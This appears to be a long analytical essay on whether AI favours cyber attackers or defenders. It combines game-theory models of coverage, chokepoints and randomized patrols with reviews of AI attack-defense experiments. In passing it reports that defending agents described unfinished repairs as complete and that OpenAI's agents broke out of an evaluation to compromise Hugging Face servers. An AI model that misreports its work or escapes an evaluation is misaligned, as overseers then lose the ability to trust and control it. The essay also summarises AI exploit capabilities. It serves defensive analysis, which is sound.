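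Patience also helps the attacker. If it kept its breaches secret and repeated the original campaign nine times, it would have about a 72 percent chance of holding at least 50 institutions, and it could then choose when to use them all at once. But if the defenders found and removed half of the intruders between campaigns, the attacker would never hold more than about twelve institutions on average. Finding intruders may therefore be as valuable as keeping them out when the attacker needs many institutions at once.

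These figures assume that breaches are independent, which is unrealistic if institutions share software or AI models. Suppose half of each institution's risk comes from a program they all use. The attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in it, which would give a 10 percent chance of breaching each institution. The other half of the risk stays independent, so the total for each institution is still 0.1 percent.

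| How breaches are related | Any one | At least 50 at once | One named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 99.8% | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Half the risk from a shared program | 95% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All 6,000 fall together or none do | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Correlation makes the attacker less likely to compromise at least one institution, but far more likely to compromise 50 at once. A hospital that looked only at its own risk would see no difference between the three cases.

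The number of successes needed matters just as much when forces are equal and the defenders can respond. In the town, when each side has 300 agents and the defenders pool theirs, an attacker that needs only one of the three institutions can always take one, because the defenders can't match an unpredictable attacker at all three. An attacker that needs two succeeds half the time, and one that needs all three always fails. Kovenock and Roberson wrote in 2010 that the game was largely unsolved for larger numbers of targets when each side needs a majority and the larger force at each target always wins it.

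### Defending chokepoints

Breaching 50 hospitals at once is nearly impossible. But if all 50 depend on one power station, that station is a chokepoint, and an attacker can disable them all by breaching it alone.

Defenders are in danger if they treat the power station like any other institution. In the game where they have 6,000 units and the attacker has 60, defenders who follow Borel's solution never put more than two units anywhere, so the attacker can take the power station with slightly more than two. But if the defenders know how important it is, they can put 60 units there, which is only 1 percent of their force. The attacker then can't take it even with all 60 of its own units, assuming that a tie goes to the defense.

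In general, the number of chokepoints that defenders can make completely safe is their force divided by the attacker's. They can secure a hundred chokepoints if they have a hundred times the attacker's force, but only one if the forces are equal. If there are two chokepoints and the attacker needs to take only one, it can split its force unpredictably between them and be practically certain of taking at least one.

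Defenders with the same total force as the attacker could secure more chokepoints if something made their force count for more. If the attacker needed more than three times the defenders' force to win at a chokepoint, as in the old rule of thumb for land warfare, the defenders could hold three. If only a tenth of the attacker's force could usefully act in one place, they could hold ten. Whether equal AI is enough to protect a country's chokepoints therefore depends heavily on how many there are and how much the layers and home advantages described earlier help.

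Backups reduce a defender's exposure. In their 2017 model, Kovenock and Roberson combine essential targets with groups of backups that fail only if the attacker destroys every member. They replace n, the number of targets, in D/(nA) with a measure of exposure, to which each essential target adds 1 and each group of k backups adds only 1/k.

One of their illustrations has six essential targets and two groups of five backups. The essential targets contribute 6 to the exposure and the backups contribute 0.4, for a total of 6.4. An attacker strong enough to always strike goes for one of the essential targets about 94 percent of the time. Giving each essential target a single backup would reduce the total to 3.4. The defender guards at most one target in each group, chosen at random, while an attacker who goes after a group must attack every target in it.

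Backups help only if the attacker has to defeat each one separately. Five servers with the same flaw are little better than one. The attacker may also have to look for combinations of targets rather than single ones. In an earlier version of the model, by Kovenock and Roberson (2015), the attacker strikes one random set of nodes that is just large enough to disconnect the network.

It sometimes makes sense to create a chokepoint deliberately. Kovenock and Roberson describe a model by Dziubiński and Goyal in which a defender designs a network and pays a fixed price for each node it makes invulnerable. For some combinations of costs, the best design is a star with a protected center. Goyal and Vigier reach a similar result for attacks that spread like computer viruses, with all the defensive resources at the center. But real protection is never perfect. If 6,000 institutions depended on a center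 with a 0.1 percent chance of failing, there would be a 0.1 percent chance of losing them all. If each institution instead had an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing, there would be practically no chance of losing even 50.

### Missing a chokepoint

These calculations assume the defenders know where their chokepoints are. Suppose there are ten, and planners have a 90 percent chance of identifying each one. The chance that they identify all ten is only 35 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance for each, they will miss at least one about 10 percent of the time.

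A missed chokepoint resembles a zero-day, and here too attackers and defenders might find and miss the same ones if they used the same AI. Defenders would have an advantage because they already have contracts and internal records that an attacker would have to steal. But when a dependency links two organizations, each may have only part of the record, and an attacker that had broken into both could know more than either.

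The defenders could make the list longer to reduce the risk of omissions, but each addition takes units from somewhere else. Defenders with 6,000 units facing an attacker with 60 can fully protect at most 100 places. Lohn writes that the United States has sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure, with systems so complex, varied and numerous that it is hard to defend them all well. Giving priority to entire sectors would therefore barely reduce the defenders' problem.

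Attackers can also move to the remaining targets. If the defenders put 60 units at each of ten chokepoints, they have 5,400 units for the other 5,990 institutions. By the Blotto formula, the attacker then takes about 33 of these on average, instead of the 30 it took from all 6,000 before. Three more ordinary institutions seems a small loss in exchange for securing ten chokepoints, each of which could bring down 50 hospitals. But securing the chokepoints doesn't stop an attacker who just wants a ransom.

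If the two sides were equal, securing even one chokepoint would take the defenders' entire force and leave the other 5,999 institutions unguarded. Defenders would probably have to accept some risk at the chokepoint too.

The models so far assume a single defender. Real institutions mostly pay for their own protection, and their interests can conflict. Kovenock and Roberson cite a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which each member of a network buys its own security against an attack that can spread, and together they spend too much. This could happen, for example, if a hospital's spending diverts the attacker to its neighbor, which then spends more too. A government that only required every institution to do more might encourage this overspending, whereas a pooled budget could protect the power station that all the hospitals need.

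Protecting a chokepoint can also reveal it. In a model by Powell that Kovenock and Roberson describe, the defender knows which of its targets are most vulnerable and the attacker doesn't. The defender wants to protect those most, but the attacker can see the protection and infer which targets are vulnerable. A defender with enough force to stop the attacker outright doesn't need secrecy, as with the 60 units at the power station. With less force, it may be better to hide the defenses or keep moving them. A hospital can't easily move its firewall, but inspectors and patrols can arrive at unpredictable times.

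## Randomized patrols at airports and ports

Since 2007, several US security agencies have used software to randomize where they send checkpoints, dogs, air marshals and patrol boats. The software solves a security game like the one with the town's single inspector. These deployments show whether an agency can apply such a model with real staff and timetables. They provide much less evidence on whether using the model prevents attacks, because serious attacks on airports and ports are rare.

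### One boat and two targets

Suppose a harbor has a ferry terminal, a fuel dock and one patrol boat. A successful attack is worth 10 to an attacker at the terminal and 4 at the dock. An attack on whichever target the boat is guarding gains nothing. The game then goes as follows:

1. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target.
2. The attacker learns these probabilities, perhaps by watching the harbor for months, but not where the boat will be on a given day. It attacks the target with the higher expected gain.
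3. The defender anticipates this response, so in step 1 it picks the probabilities that leave it best off.

This is a *Stackelberg game*, a model economists first used to study competition between two firms. If the boat guards the terminal with probability p, the attacker's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) at the terminal and 4p at the dock. The attacker will choose the target with the higher expected payoff, so the defender does best by making the two equal, which happens at p = 5/7.

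| Boat's schedule | Expected gain at terminal | Expected gain at dock | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the terminal | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Half the time at each | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5/7 terminal, 2/7 dock | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Splitting the time evenly is worse than never guarding the dock. If the harbor also had a small marina worth 1, the best schedule would leave it unguarded, because the attacker could expect to gain 2.9 by attacking elsewhere. A defender who knows what its targets are worth therefore doesn't always have to cover all of them.

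The figure of 2.9 is for an attacker who knows the probabilities and calculates perfectly, so a more intelligent attacker could not do better without more information. Choosing the day doesn't help either if each day's draw is independent and secret, which takes away part of the attacker's initiative. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) compare this to rock, paper, scissors in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. A player who commits first to a single move is sure to lose, but committing first to a random mix never leaves that player worse off in equilibrium.

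Randomization can't make up for a shortage of patrols. With n equally valuable targets and one patrol, the best schedule guards each target with probability 1/n.

| Equal targets | Chance that a given target is guarded | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 6,000 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Thin coverage may still deter an attacker that has a lot to lose. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one, so it stays away only if the chance of meeting a guard is at least 75 percent. If it lost 270 at a guarded target instead, a 10 percent chance would be enough. Neither penalty would deter a misaligned AI that expected to be deleted anyway.

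### Checkpoints and dogs in Los Angeles

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November they started using it to assign dog teams to terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) reports that the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so a checkpoint open one day was closed the next.

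The police don't know what kind of attacker they face. ARMOR's model includes several types, such as smugglers and terrorists, each with its own probability and its own values for the targets. In the model, every type is perfectly rational and can choose not to attack. Some attackers may gain from the publicity of being caught.

Merging all the attacker types into one game would make it enormous. ARMOR's algorithm, DOBSS, keeps a separate payoff table for each type and finds the best schedule against all of them together. It does so by solving a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the largest dog-patrol problem, the police had 784 options and each attacker had eight, one for each of seven terminals and one for no attack. DOBSS solved it for four attacker types within 80 seconds, while an older method couldn't handle more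 than two types within 20 minutes.

In simulations by Jain and colleagues, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the defender an average score of 1.11, while six teams that covered all terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. ARMOR's algorithm maximizes this same score, so with equal numbers of dogs its schedule could not have scored lower than equal coverage. The comparison shows how much equal coverage wastes if the police have valued their targets correctly, but it doesn't test whether those values are correct.

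The old schedules had never placed a checkpoint on the same road two days in a row. In another simulation, Jain and colleagues tested schedules like these against an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. They did worse than ARMOR's schedules. An AI attacker could presumably find subtler patterns, which makes it more important to have a good random number generator choose the schedule instead of a person.

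### Marshals who have to get home

The US Federal Air Marshal Service puts undercover officers on commercial flights. An outside review had recommended that it choose flights less predictably, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The service then tried a program called IRIS, which Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe in *IRIS*.

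Air marshals need flights that connect and eventually bring them home, but an attacker can choose any single flight. Suppose one round trip consists of two flights worth 5 each to an attacker, and another of flights worth 9 and 1. If a planner covers the trips equally because each is worth 10 in total, the attacker will choose the flight worth 9 and expect to gain 4.5. The best schedule covers the second trip 9/14 of the time, which lowers the attacker's expected gain to about 3.2.

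IRIS uses an algorithm called ERASER-C, which relies on the fact that the outcome depends only on whether the attacked flight has a marshal. For example, there are 120 ways to place three guards at ten sites, but only ten probabilities matter, one for each site. The algorithm produced a week's schedule for 2,571 flights within 15 minutes. The planners entered 114 general risk values, such as values for particular cities, and IRIS used them to calculate payoffs for every flight. Entering the payoffs by hand would have taken 10,284 values.

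IRIS also assumes a perfectly rational attacker. In tests with real flights but invented payoffs, covering every trip with equal probability scored 19 percent worse than IRIS, and covering trips in proportion to their value scored 9 percent worse. As with ARMOR, the tests judged the program by the same score it was maximizing. The Air Marshal Service ran its own evaluation and kept the details secret. It told the developers that IRIS met its requirements, and it began a pilot program in October 2009.

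### Patrol boats in Boston

The US Coast Guard began using the PROTECT software in the Port of Boston in April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) divides the port into nine patrol areas. Each patrol leaves a base and returns to it within a time limit. The crew can make short stops in many areas or longer stops in a few, and longer stops are more likely to catch an attacker. To keep the problem manageable, the software merges patrols that differ only in the order of their stops and drops those that are worse than another patrol in every respect.

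Unlike the earlier systems, PROTECT assumes that human attackers make mistakes. Its *quantal response* model gives the probability that an attacker chooses target i as

q_i = e^(λG_i) / Σ_j e^(λG_j)

where G_i is the attacker's expected gain at that target and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches perfect rationality. If one of two targets offers one point more than the other, an attacker with λ = 0.5 picks the better target 62 percent of the time, and one with λ = 4 does so 98 percent of the time. An and colleagues treated this as the plausible range and set λ to 1.5, where the figure is 82 percent. An algorithm called PASAQ then computes a schedule that is optimal to within a guaranteed error.

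An AI attacker would probably make fewer mistakes than a human. If patrols always went as planned, a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker would do at least as well against it as PROTECT's. But crews sometimes have to leave a patrol for other duties. When An and colleagues included such interruptions, PROTECT's schedule did better than the other at every value of λ they tested, up to 6. Allowing for disruptions to the defenders' patrols may therefore matter as much as estimating the attacker's skill.

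The Coast Guard also compared real patrols before and after the change. Before it, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were very infrequent on another, and crews did not consistently visit the most valuable targets more often. Both problems largely disappeared afterward. This is good evidence that the software made patrols less predictable, but Defense Media Network reports that the Coast Guard chose Boston partly for its relatively simple geography, so larger ports could be harder.

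### Catches and deterrence

At Los Angeles airport, checkpoints detected four drug offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. In Boston, there were no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT. Crews reported some afterward, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff.

Neither increase can be credited to the software alone. The number of checkpoints in Los Angeles varied, as Jain and colleagues warn. In Boston, the Coast Guard gave crews better guidance at the same time. Catches are also a poor measure of deterrence, because a checkpoint that scares smugglers away should eventually catch fewer of them. The attacker in the model spends months studying the checkpoints, which someone who drives to the airport with drugs in the car has probably not done.

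More direct evidence comes from a Coast Guard team that plays the part of attackers linked to al-Qaeda. The team judged that the Boston patrols deterred attacks more effectively after PROTECT than before, though it had to imagine what a terrorist would think.

Jain and colleagues explain why they didn't run a controlled trial. The police would have had to alternate between old and new schedules for six months or more while everything else stayed the same, and attackers watching the airport would have responded to the mix of schedules. The rarity of attacks also makes the effect of randomization hard to measure. Suppose a port faces one serious attempt every 20 years on average, and randomization cuts that rate in half. The chance of a decade without any attempt would rise only from 61 to 78 percent, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that randomization worked.

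Government auditors had similar doubts about the air marshals. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that the service ignored risk when it first divided its resources between domestic and international flights, and that it chose its domestic focus areas in 2014 using professional judgment instead of a risk assessment. A program that optimizes schedules within each group of flights can't correct a poor division between the groups. A later audit, described in KJZZ's radio report *GAO* (2017), found that the government lacked data on the marshals' effectiveness.

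It is unclear which of these systems are still in use. By 2010, ARMOR had run for more than two years. PROTECT spread to New York in early 2012 and then to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive. Pita, Tambe and colleagues developed a related program, GUARDS, to help allocate security resources at more than 400 airports, and the government was still evaluating it in 2012. The Air Marshal Service had $735 million in funding in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO, but it is unclear whether it still uses IRIS.

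### When the attacker sees the draw

All three systems are designed on the assumption that the attacker knows the probabilities but not the day's schedule. Suppose the harbor attacker instead sees where the boat is each morning and immediately strikes the other target. The attacker then gains 4 on five days out of seven and 10 on the other two, an average of 5.7. That is twice the original 2.9, and worse for the defender than keeping the boat at the terminal permanently. An attacker who can also wait for the boat to go to the dock gains 10 every time.

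An attacker that sees a gap in coverage can use it only if it acts before the gap closes. A human team that sees the patrol boat leave may need hours to reach the terminal, and the boat could be back by then. An AI inside a hospital's network could strike within seconds of a security scan ending. Equally fast defenders could scan more often, but they would also need to hide when each scan starts and ends. Air marshals work undercover for a similar reason, and their service has changed check-in and boarding procedures to protect their anonymity.

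An attacker who learns whether a few targets are protected can infer a lot about the others. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies attackers who get this information through surveillance or an insider. It finds that ignoring such leaks can leave the defender much worse off, and that accounting for them makes a central step in computing the best schedule *NP-hard*, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

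Suppose two boats guard four piers, each pier has a guard half the time, and the attacker can see only pier 1. If the boats always go to piers 1 and 2 together or 3 and 4 together, the attacker can always find an unguarded pier. If all six pairs of piers are equally likely, the attacker's chance of success falls to 83 percent, which is still higher than the 50 percent it would have if it saw nothing. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) uses this general approach, keeping the schedule as random as possible so that seeing one target reveals less about the others.

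Defenders have better prospects if an attack takes time. In the basic model of *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015), the attacker sees every move and can wait forever, but each target takes a certain number of turns to attack, and the attack fails if the patrol arrives within that time. A patrol that circles ten targets, moving once per turn, returns to each one every ten turns, so it stops any attack that takes longer than that, even if the attacker always knows where the patrol is. If AI makes both the patrol and the attack ten times faster, the patrol still stops the same attacks. But however fast the patrol is, it can't interrupt an attack that takes no time. The paper also adds alarms that don't reveal the exact location of an attack.

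In *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019), the attacker sees the patroller only at the place it plans to attack. The attacker's best plan is to wait a certain number of turns after the patroller leaves before attacking, restarting the count if the patroller returns. On several networks, the attacker can play optimally without knowing how the patroller moves.

### Striking several targets at once

ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT also model an attacker who strikes only one target. An and colleagues list coordinated attacks and real-time surveillance as problems for future work. In the harbor, an attacker who strikes both targets at once gains 5.7 on average, the same as one who sees the boat, because either attacker always hits the unguarded target.

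More generally, if m patrols cover n equal targets at random and the attacker strikes k targets, the attacker can expect k(1 − m/n) successes. Suppose 60 inspection teams cover 6,000 institutions, the attacker can strike one at a time, and AI then multiplies both sides' capacity by the same factor.

| Growth on both sides | Inspection teams | Simultaneous strikes | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
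| None | 60 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 600 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 times | 3,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 times | 6,000 | 100 | 0 |

As in the earlier model of software flaws, equal growth helps the attacker until coverage reaches half the targets, and then helps the defenders. Monitoring software could reach full coverage more easily than patrol boats, because every institution can install the same program, just as it can install the same patch. Defenders would then not need to randomize the monitoring, although they might still have to ration thorough scans and the experts who investigate alarms. Full coverage stops every attack only if each defender wins whenever it is present, as these patrol examples assume.

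## Experiments with AI attackers and AI defenders

Researchers have begun to set AI agents against each other on simulated systems to test whether defending a target stops an attack there. In these tests, AI defenders often fail to protect targets they are actively defending, and AI attackers often fail too. Most of the tests involve one target at a time, so they show how two equally capable sides perform at a single target but not across all the targets in a town.

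### Fifteen-minute matches

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. One AI agent on each team tried to break into the other team's machine while a second agent defended their own. The defending agents had full control of their machines, while the attacking agents got only a network address. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

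| Outcome | Machines (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains access | 13 | 28% |
| Defender finds a flaw | 28 | 61% |
| Defender patches a flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defender patches a flaw and the service stays fully available | 11 | 24% |
| The same, and nobody breaks in | 7 | 15% |

Defenders patched flaws about twice as often as attackers broke in, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But defending agents often lost uptime by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and a hospital can't accept a patch that takes its records offline. If only patches with full uptime count, the defenders' rate falls to 24 percent, and the difference from the attackers' 28 percent could easily be due to chance. This doesn't show that the two sides were equal, because with so few machines the results are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defense to a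 22-point lead for attack.

Patching a flaw also didn't always keep attackers out. In the match-by-match results, they got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing. They may have entered the patched machines before the patch or through another flaw, or machines with obvious flaws may have been easy both to patch and to attack. The strictest measure, though, understates how well the machines' owners did. Of the 18 machines that stayed fully available with no intrusion, it doesn't count 11 as successful defenses because their defenders had patched nothing.

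Balassone and colleagues reject the idea that AI must favor attackers. They note that the usual arguments for it, such as the attacker needing only one working exploit, come from risk models rather than contests. In their contests, attackers had no significant lead even under the strictest definition of defense. Attackers tended to run out of time, and only one team took full control of its opponent's machine. They also suggest that language models are better at recognizing familiar patterns than at inventing attacks, but the matches don't test that explanation.

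The researchers acknowledge that slow patching is a real problem for many organizations, but they deliberately left out such delays to compare the two roles under equal conditions. The matches are therefore some evidence that attacking isn't inherently easier for AI than defending, but they didn't test whether attackers gain an advantage from delays or from having many targets. Humans also had to redirect the agents at times, and two of the researchers are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents.

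If ten such machines each faced one attacker with a 28 percent chance of getting in, and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one machine was breached and about a three-in-a-million chance that all ten were.

### Attacks with nobody defending

Fifteen minutes is too short for many attacks. Researchers have given attackers more time in tests without a defender. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent received a description of each vulnerability and an input that triggers it, then had two hours to write an exploit that uses the vulnerability to run unauthorized code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120.

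These results are for software with some standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded with 45 and GPT-5.5 with 21, so the protections stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83 percent of GPT-5.5's. Protections like these add coverage with little extra effort because they come with the software and need no AI agent to run them. The researchers had also switched off the AI companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit.

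The agents often got in through a flaw other than the one they were assigned. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of the 226 cases where it gained control, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. A defender who had fixed only the assigned flaw would not have stopped those attacks.

The two models also exploited 91 of the same flaws, when about 21 would be expected if their successes were independent. Some flaws are presumably easy for any capable model, and others may be impossible to exploit. This kind of overlap favors defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, as long as defenders look for the flaws first and repair them.

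The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on longer attacks. One is a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

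AISI states that these networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. In July 2026, AISI still listed the same gaps, although it had announced plans to add active defenses. These results are therefore evidence about what an AI could do to a weakly defended utility after getting inside, but not about whether an equally capable defender would stop it.

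### Patches with nobody attacking

The AI Cyber Challenge tested AI defenders. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of these (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 percent found and 25 percent patched in the semifinal a year earlier. The finalists also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them.

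Patches took an average of 45 minutes to submit. Even if every patch had been installed immediately, an attacker that found the same 54 planted flaws could still have used the 11 that were left unpatched. All seven systems missed another nine, so an attacker that searched differently might have had more.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of any successful submission, such as a patch or a demonstration that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws, planted and real, that they patched. This is much higher than $152 partly because seven teams worked on the same software.

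This is also the only one of these experiments in which each defender had to protect many different pieces of software, with 48 projects in the scored part. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems' stability explained most of the difference in scores. Two leading systems stalled partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The team Theori also lost second place because of penalties for wrong submissions, and only 32 percent of its patches were accurate. A defender with many systems to protect can therefore fail by breaking down under the workload, most of which an attacker looking for one weak project could avoid.

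AISI has also used AI models defensively on a system closer to a live one. Over two weeks, its staff had several models search a staging copy of its own research platform for misconfigurations, again with no attacker opposing them, and fixed several real problems.

### Repairs under continued attack

A patch that passes its tests may still fail once an attacker has studied it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in five software environments with flaws that had no published solutions, so models couldn't have learned the answers in advance. They first had AI systems attack and repair the software in separate tasks. Average repair scores were higher in two environments, and average attack scores were higher in the other three. The researchers caution that the two scores measure different things on different scales.

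They also tested three AI systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws. To succeed, an attacker only had to trigger the flaw, which is much easier than building a full exploit, as *ExploitGym* requires.

| Model | Flaws triggered | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The first two models were clearly better at attack than at repair. The third did better at repair than at attack, but the difference could be due to chance. It repaired almost as many flaws as GPT-5.5 but triggered far fewer, so its better balance came from being weaker at attack.

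In a separate contest, attackers and defenders took turns on the same software. The attacker could read each patch before responding, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code.

The rules account for some of that result, because an attacker also won if the patch broke the program, whether or not any exploit worked. The 117 rounds were not independent trials, since they continued the same sessions, and the researchers examined only five of them in detail. In one, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and a later attack succeeded. That case shows that a visible patch can fail against an adaptive attacker, but not how often this happens.

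Another measurement better shows how often repairs are incomplete. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 points at which a defender's work had stopped the original exploit. In 92 cases, or 18 percent, at least one other exploit still worked. Some of these were unfinished repairs, so the rate for final patches could be lower. It could also be higher, because exploits that nobody tried might have worked.

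The defending agents were also poor judges of their own work. In the nonpublic environments, agents described 12 scored repairs as complete, but 9 of them received less than full marks. A small utility that relied on its AI to report when a flaw was fixed would often be misinformed.

### Malware that adapts to patrols

Defenders can also hunt for intruders who are already inside their systems. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built malware that adapts to its surroundings and a defense that looks for unusual behavior, then ran them against each other over four generations. Patrols searched the machines every 90 seconds and shut down any malware they found. Both sides used small, specialized models, so the experiment didn't test leading AI systems.

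The first defense, a blocklist of known threats, raised no alerts in 12 tests. Luo points out that such a defense puts no pressure on malware to change. When the defense switched to looking for unusual behavior, it eliminated all nine versions of the malware. But the fourth generation produced a version that survived all three of its runs, completed its tasks and went undetected through six rounds of patrols. Had the experiment ended after the first nine versions failed, the defense would have appeared to win.

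Luo argues that the longer-term balance favors a defender who concentrates on keeping malware from spreading. The survival results are too few to settle this, since even a version with a 40 percent chance of surviving each run would survive all three about 6 percent of the time. One person also designed both sides, so other malware or another defense might have done quite differently. In a separate evaluation, the detector caught 93 percent of the malware's activity but had a false-positive rate of nearly 4 percent, which could mean many false alarms to check in a busy hospital.

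### Testing many targets

The experiments differ in what they give each side:

| Experiment | AI attacker | AI defender | What the defender protects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack/defense matches | Yes | Yes | One machine | Shared 15-minute clock |
| *ExploitGym* | Yes | No | Nothing | Two hours per flaw |
| 32-step network attack | Yes | No | Nothing | Fixed computing budget |
| AI Cyber Challenge | No | Yes | 48 projects | Set by the organizers |
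| Repeated repairs | Yes | Yes | One program at a time | Alternating turns |
| Adaptive malware | Yes | Yes | Copies of one machine | Regular patrols |

None of these experiments combines an active attacker with many different targets and a free choice of when to strike. The defenders in the 15-minute matches had to watch for attacks only during the match. With costs split evenly between attack and defense, each agent cost a little over $2 per match. At that rate, a defending agent that ran all year would cost about $79,000, while an attacker that waited and struck once would still cost about $2. A real defender could use cheaper monitoring software most of the time and run an AI agent only when something looked wrong, but it would then depend on that software to detect the attack.

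The defenders also had permission to change whatever they were protecting, which the bank's AI did not have at the water utility. Every defender already had an AI. Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, doubts that schools and small utilities will have the time and resources to train and run their own defensive agents. She cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times more likely to complete a security program than those working alone.

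An experiment on coverage could use 100 simulated institutions and give the attacker and the defenders the same total number of agents. Researchers could then change one condition at a time:

- the number of institutions, from one to 100, with the total forces unchanged
- whether the attack comes at a known time or the attacker can wait
- whether defenders can lend each other agents and install each other's patches, or each owner has to approve changes separately
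- whether the institutions share software
- whether the attacker needs one institution, fifty at once or one in particular

If attackers succeeded more often as the number of institutions grew, that would be direct evidence that the coverage burden matters even when both sides have equal AI. If this happened only when each owner had to approve changes, the main problem would be divided ownership. The researchers would need to measure whether the hospital and the pumps kept working, since a count of patches could again mislead. Attackers should also lose something when defenders catch them, such as some of their agents, or the experiment would reward endless attempts.

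Such an experiment would also need strong isolation. Heldt and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation in July 2026 and compromised servers at the AI company Hugging Face.

Researchers would need roughly 93 runs of each version to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 30 percent success rate and a 50 percent one. With 100 agents on each side, comparing two versions would cost about $84,000 at the price of the 15-minute matches. If the attacker could wait for up to two weeks and every agent ran the whole time, the same comparison would cost more than $110 million. Researchers would probably have to simulate most of the waiting or pause the agents until something happened.

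## Field data on which institutions have AI defenses

In the experiments, every defender had an AI agent and permission to change the system it was protecting. The town's bank might well have had both by late 2026. The hospital and the water utility could apply for access to similar AI, but they would still need someone to check the AI's findings, a fix from whoever wrote the software, and a time to stop the pumps and install it. AI companies now publish figures on these steps, mainly on the early ones.

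### From discovery to installation

If the program that controls the utility's pumps has a flaw, the utility is protected only after seven steps, which may involve several organizations.

| Step | What AI had changed by late 2026 | What it still waits on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Models search whole programs | Access to the code |
| Checking that it is real | Models help sort the findings | Expert reviewers |
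| Telling the maintainers | Little | The maintainers' time |
| Writing a patch | Models draft fixes | Approval by the maintainers |
| Releasing it | Some companies release patches faster | Release schedules |
| Testing by each user | Models can help with some tests | Staff and spare equipment |
| Installing it | Little, where users install patches themselves | Downtime, contracts, permission |

Speeding up the early steps helps less than it might seem, because a released patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a patch is released 60 days after the flaw is discovered, and the utility needs another 90 to test and install it. If AI cuts the 60 days to six, the total falls from 150 days to 96. But the utility is still exposed for 90 days to anyone who has studied the patch, and the PaperCut attacker needed only a few hours.

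### Project Glasswing

The most detailed public figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected defenders access to its Mythos model before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven other organizations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

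In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including more from power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many of them maintain software on which others depend, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Access therefore went first to organizations that many others rely on. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need similarly capable tools. The roughly 200 partners would be about 0.1% of that group even if it numbered only 200,000.

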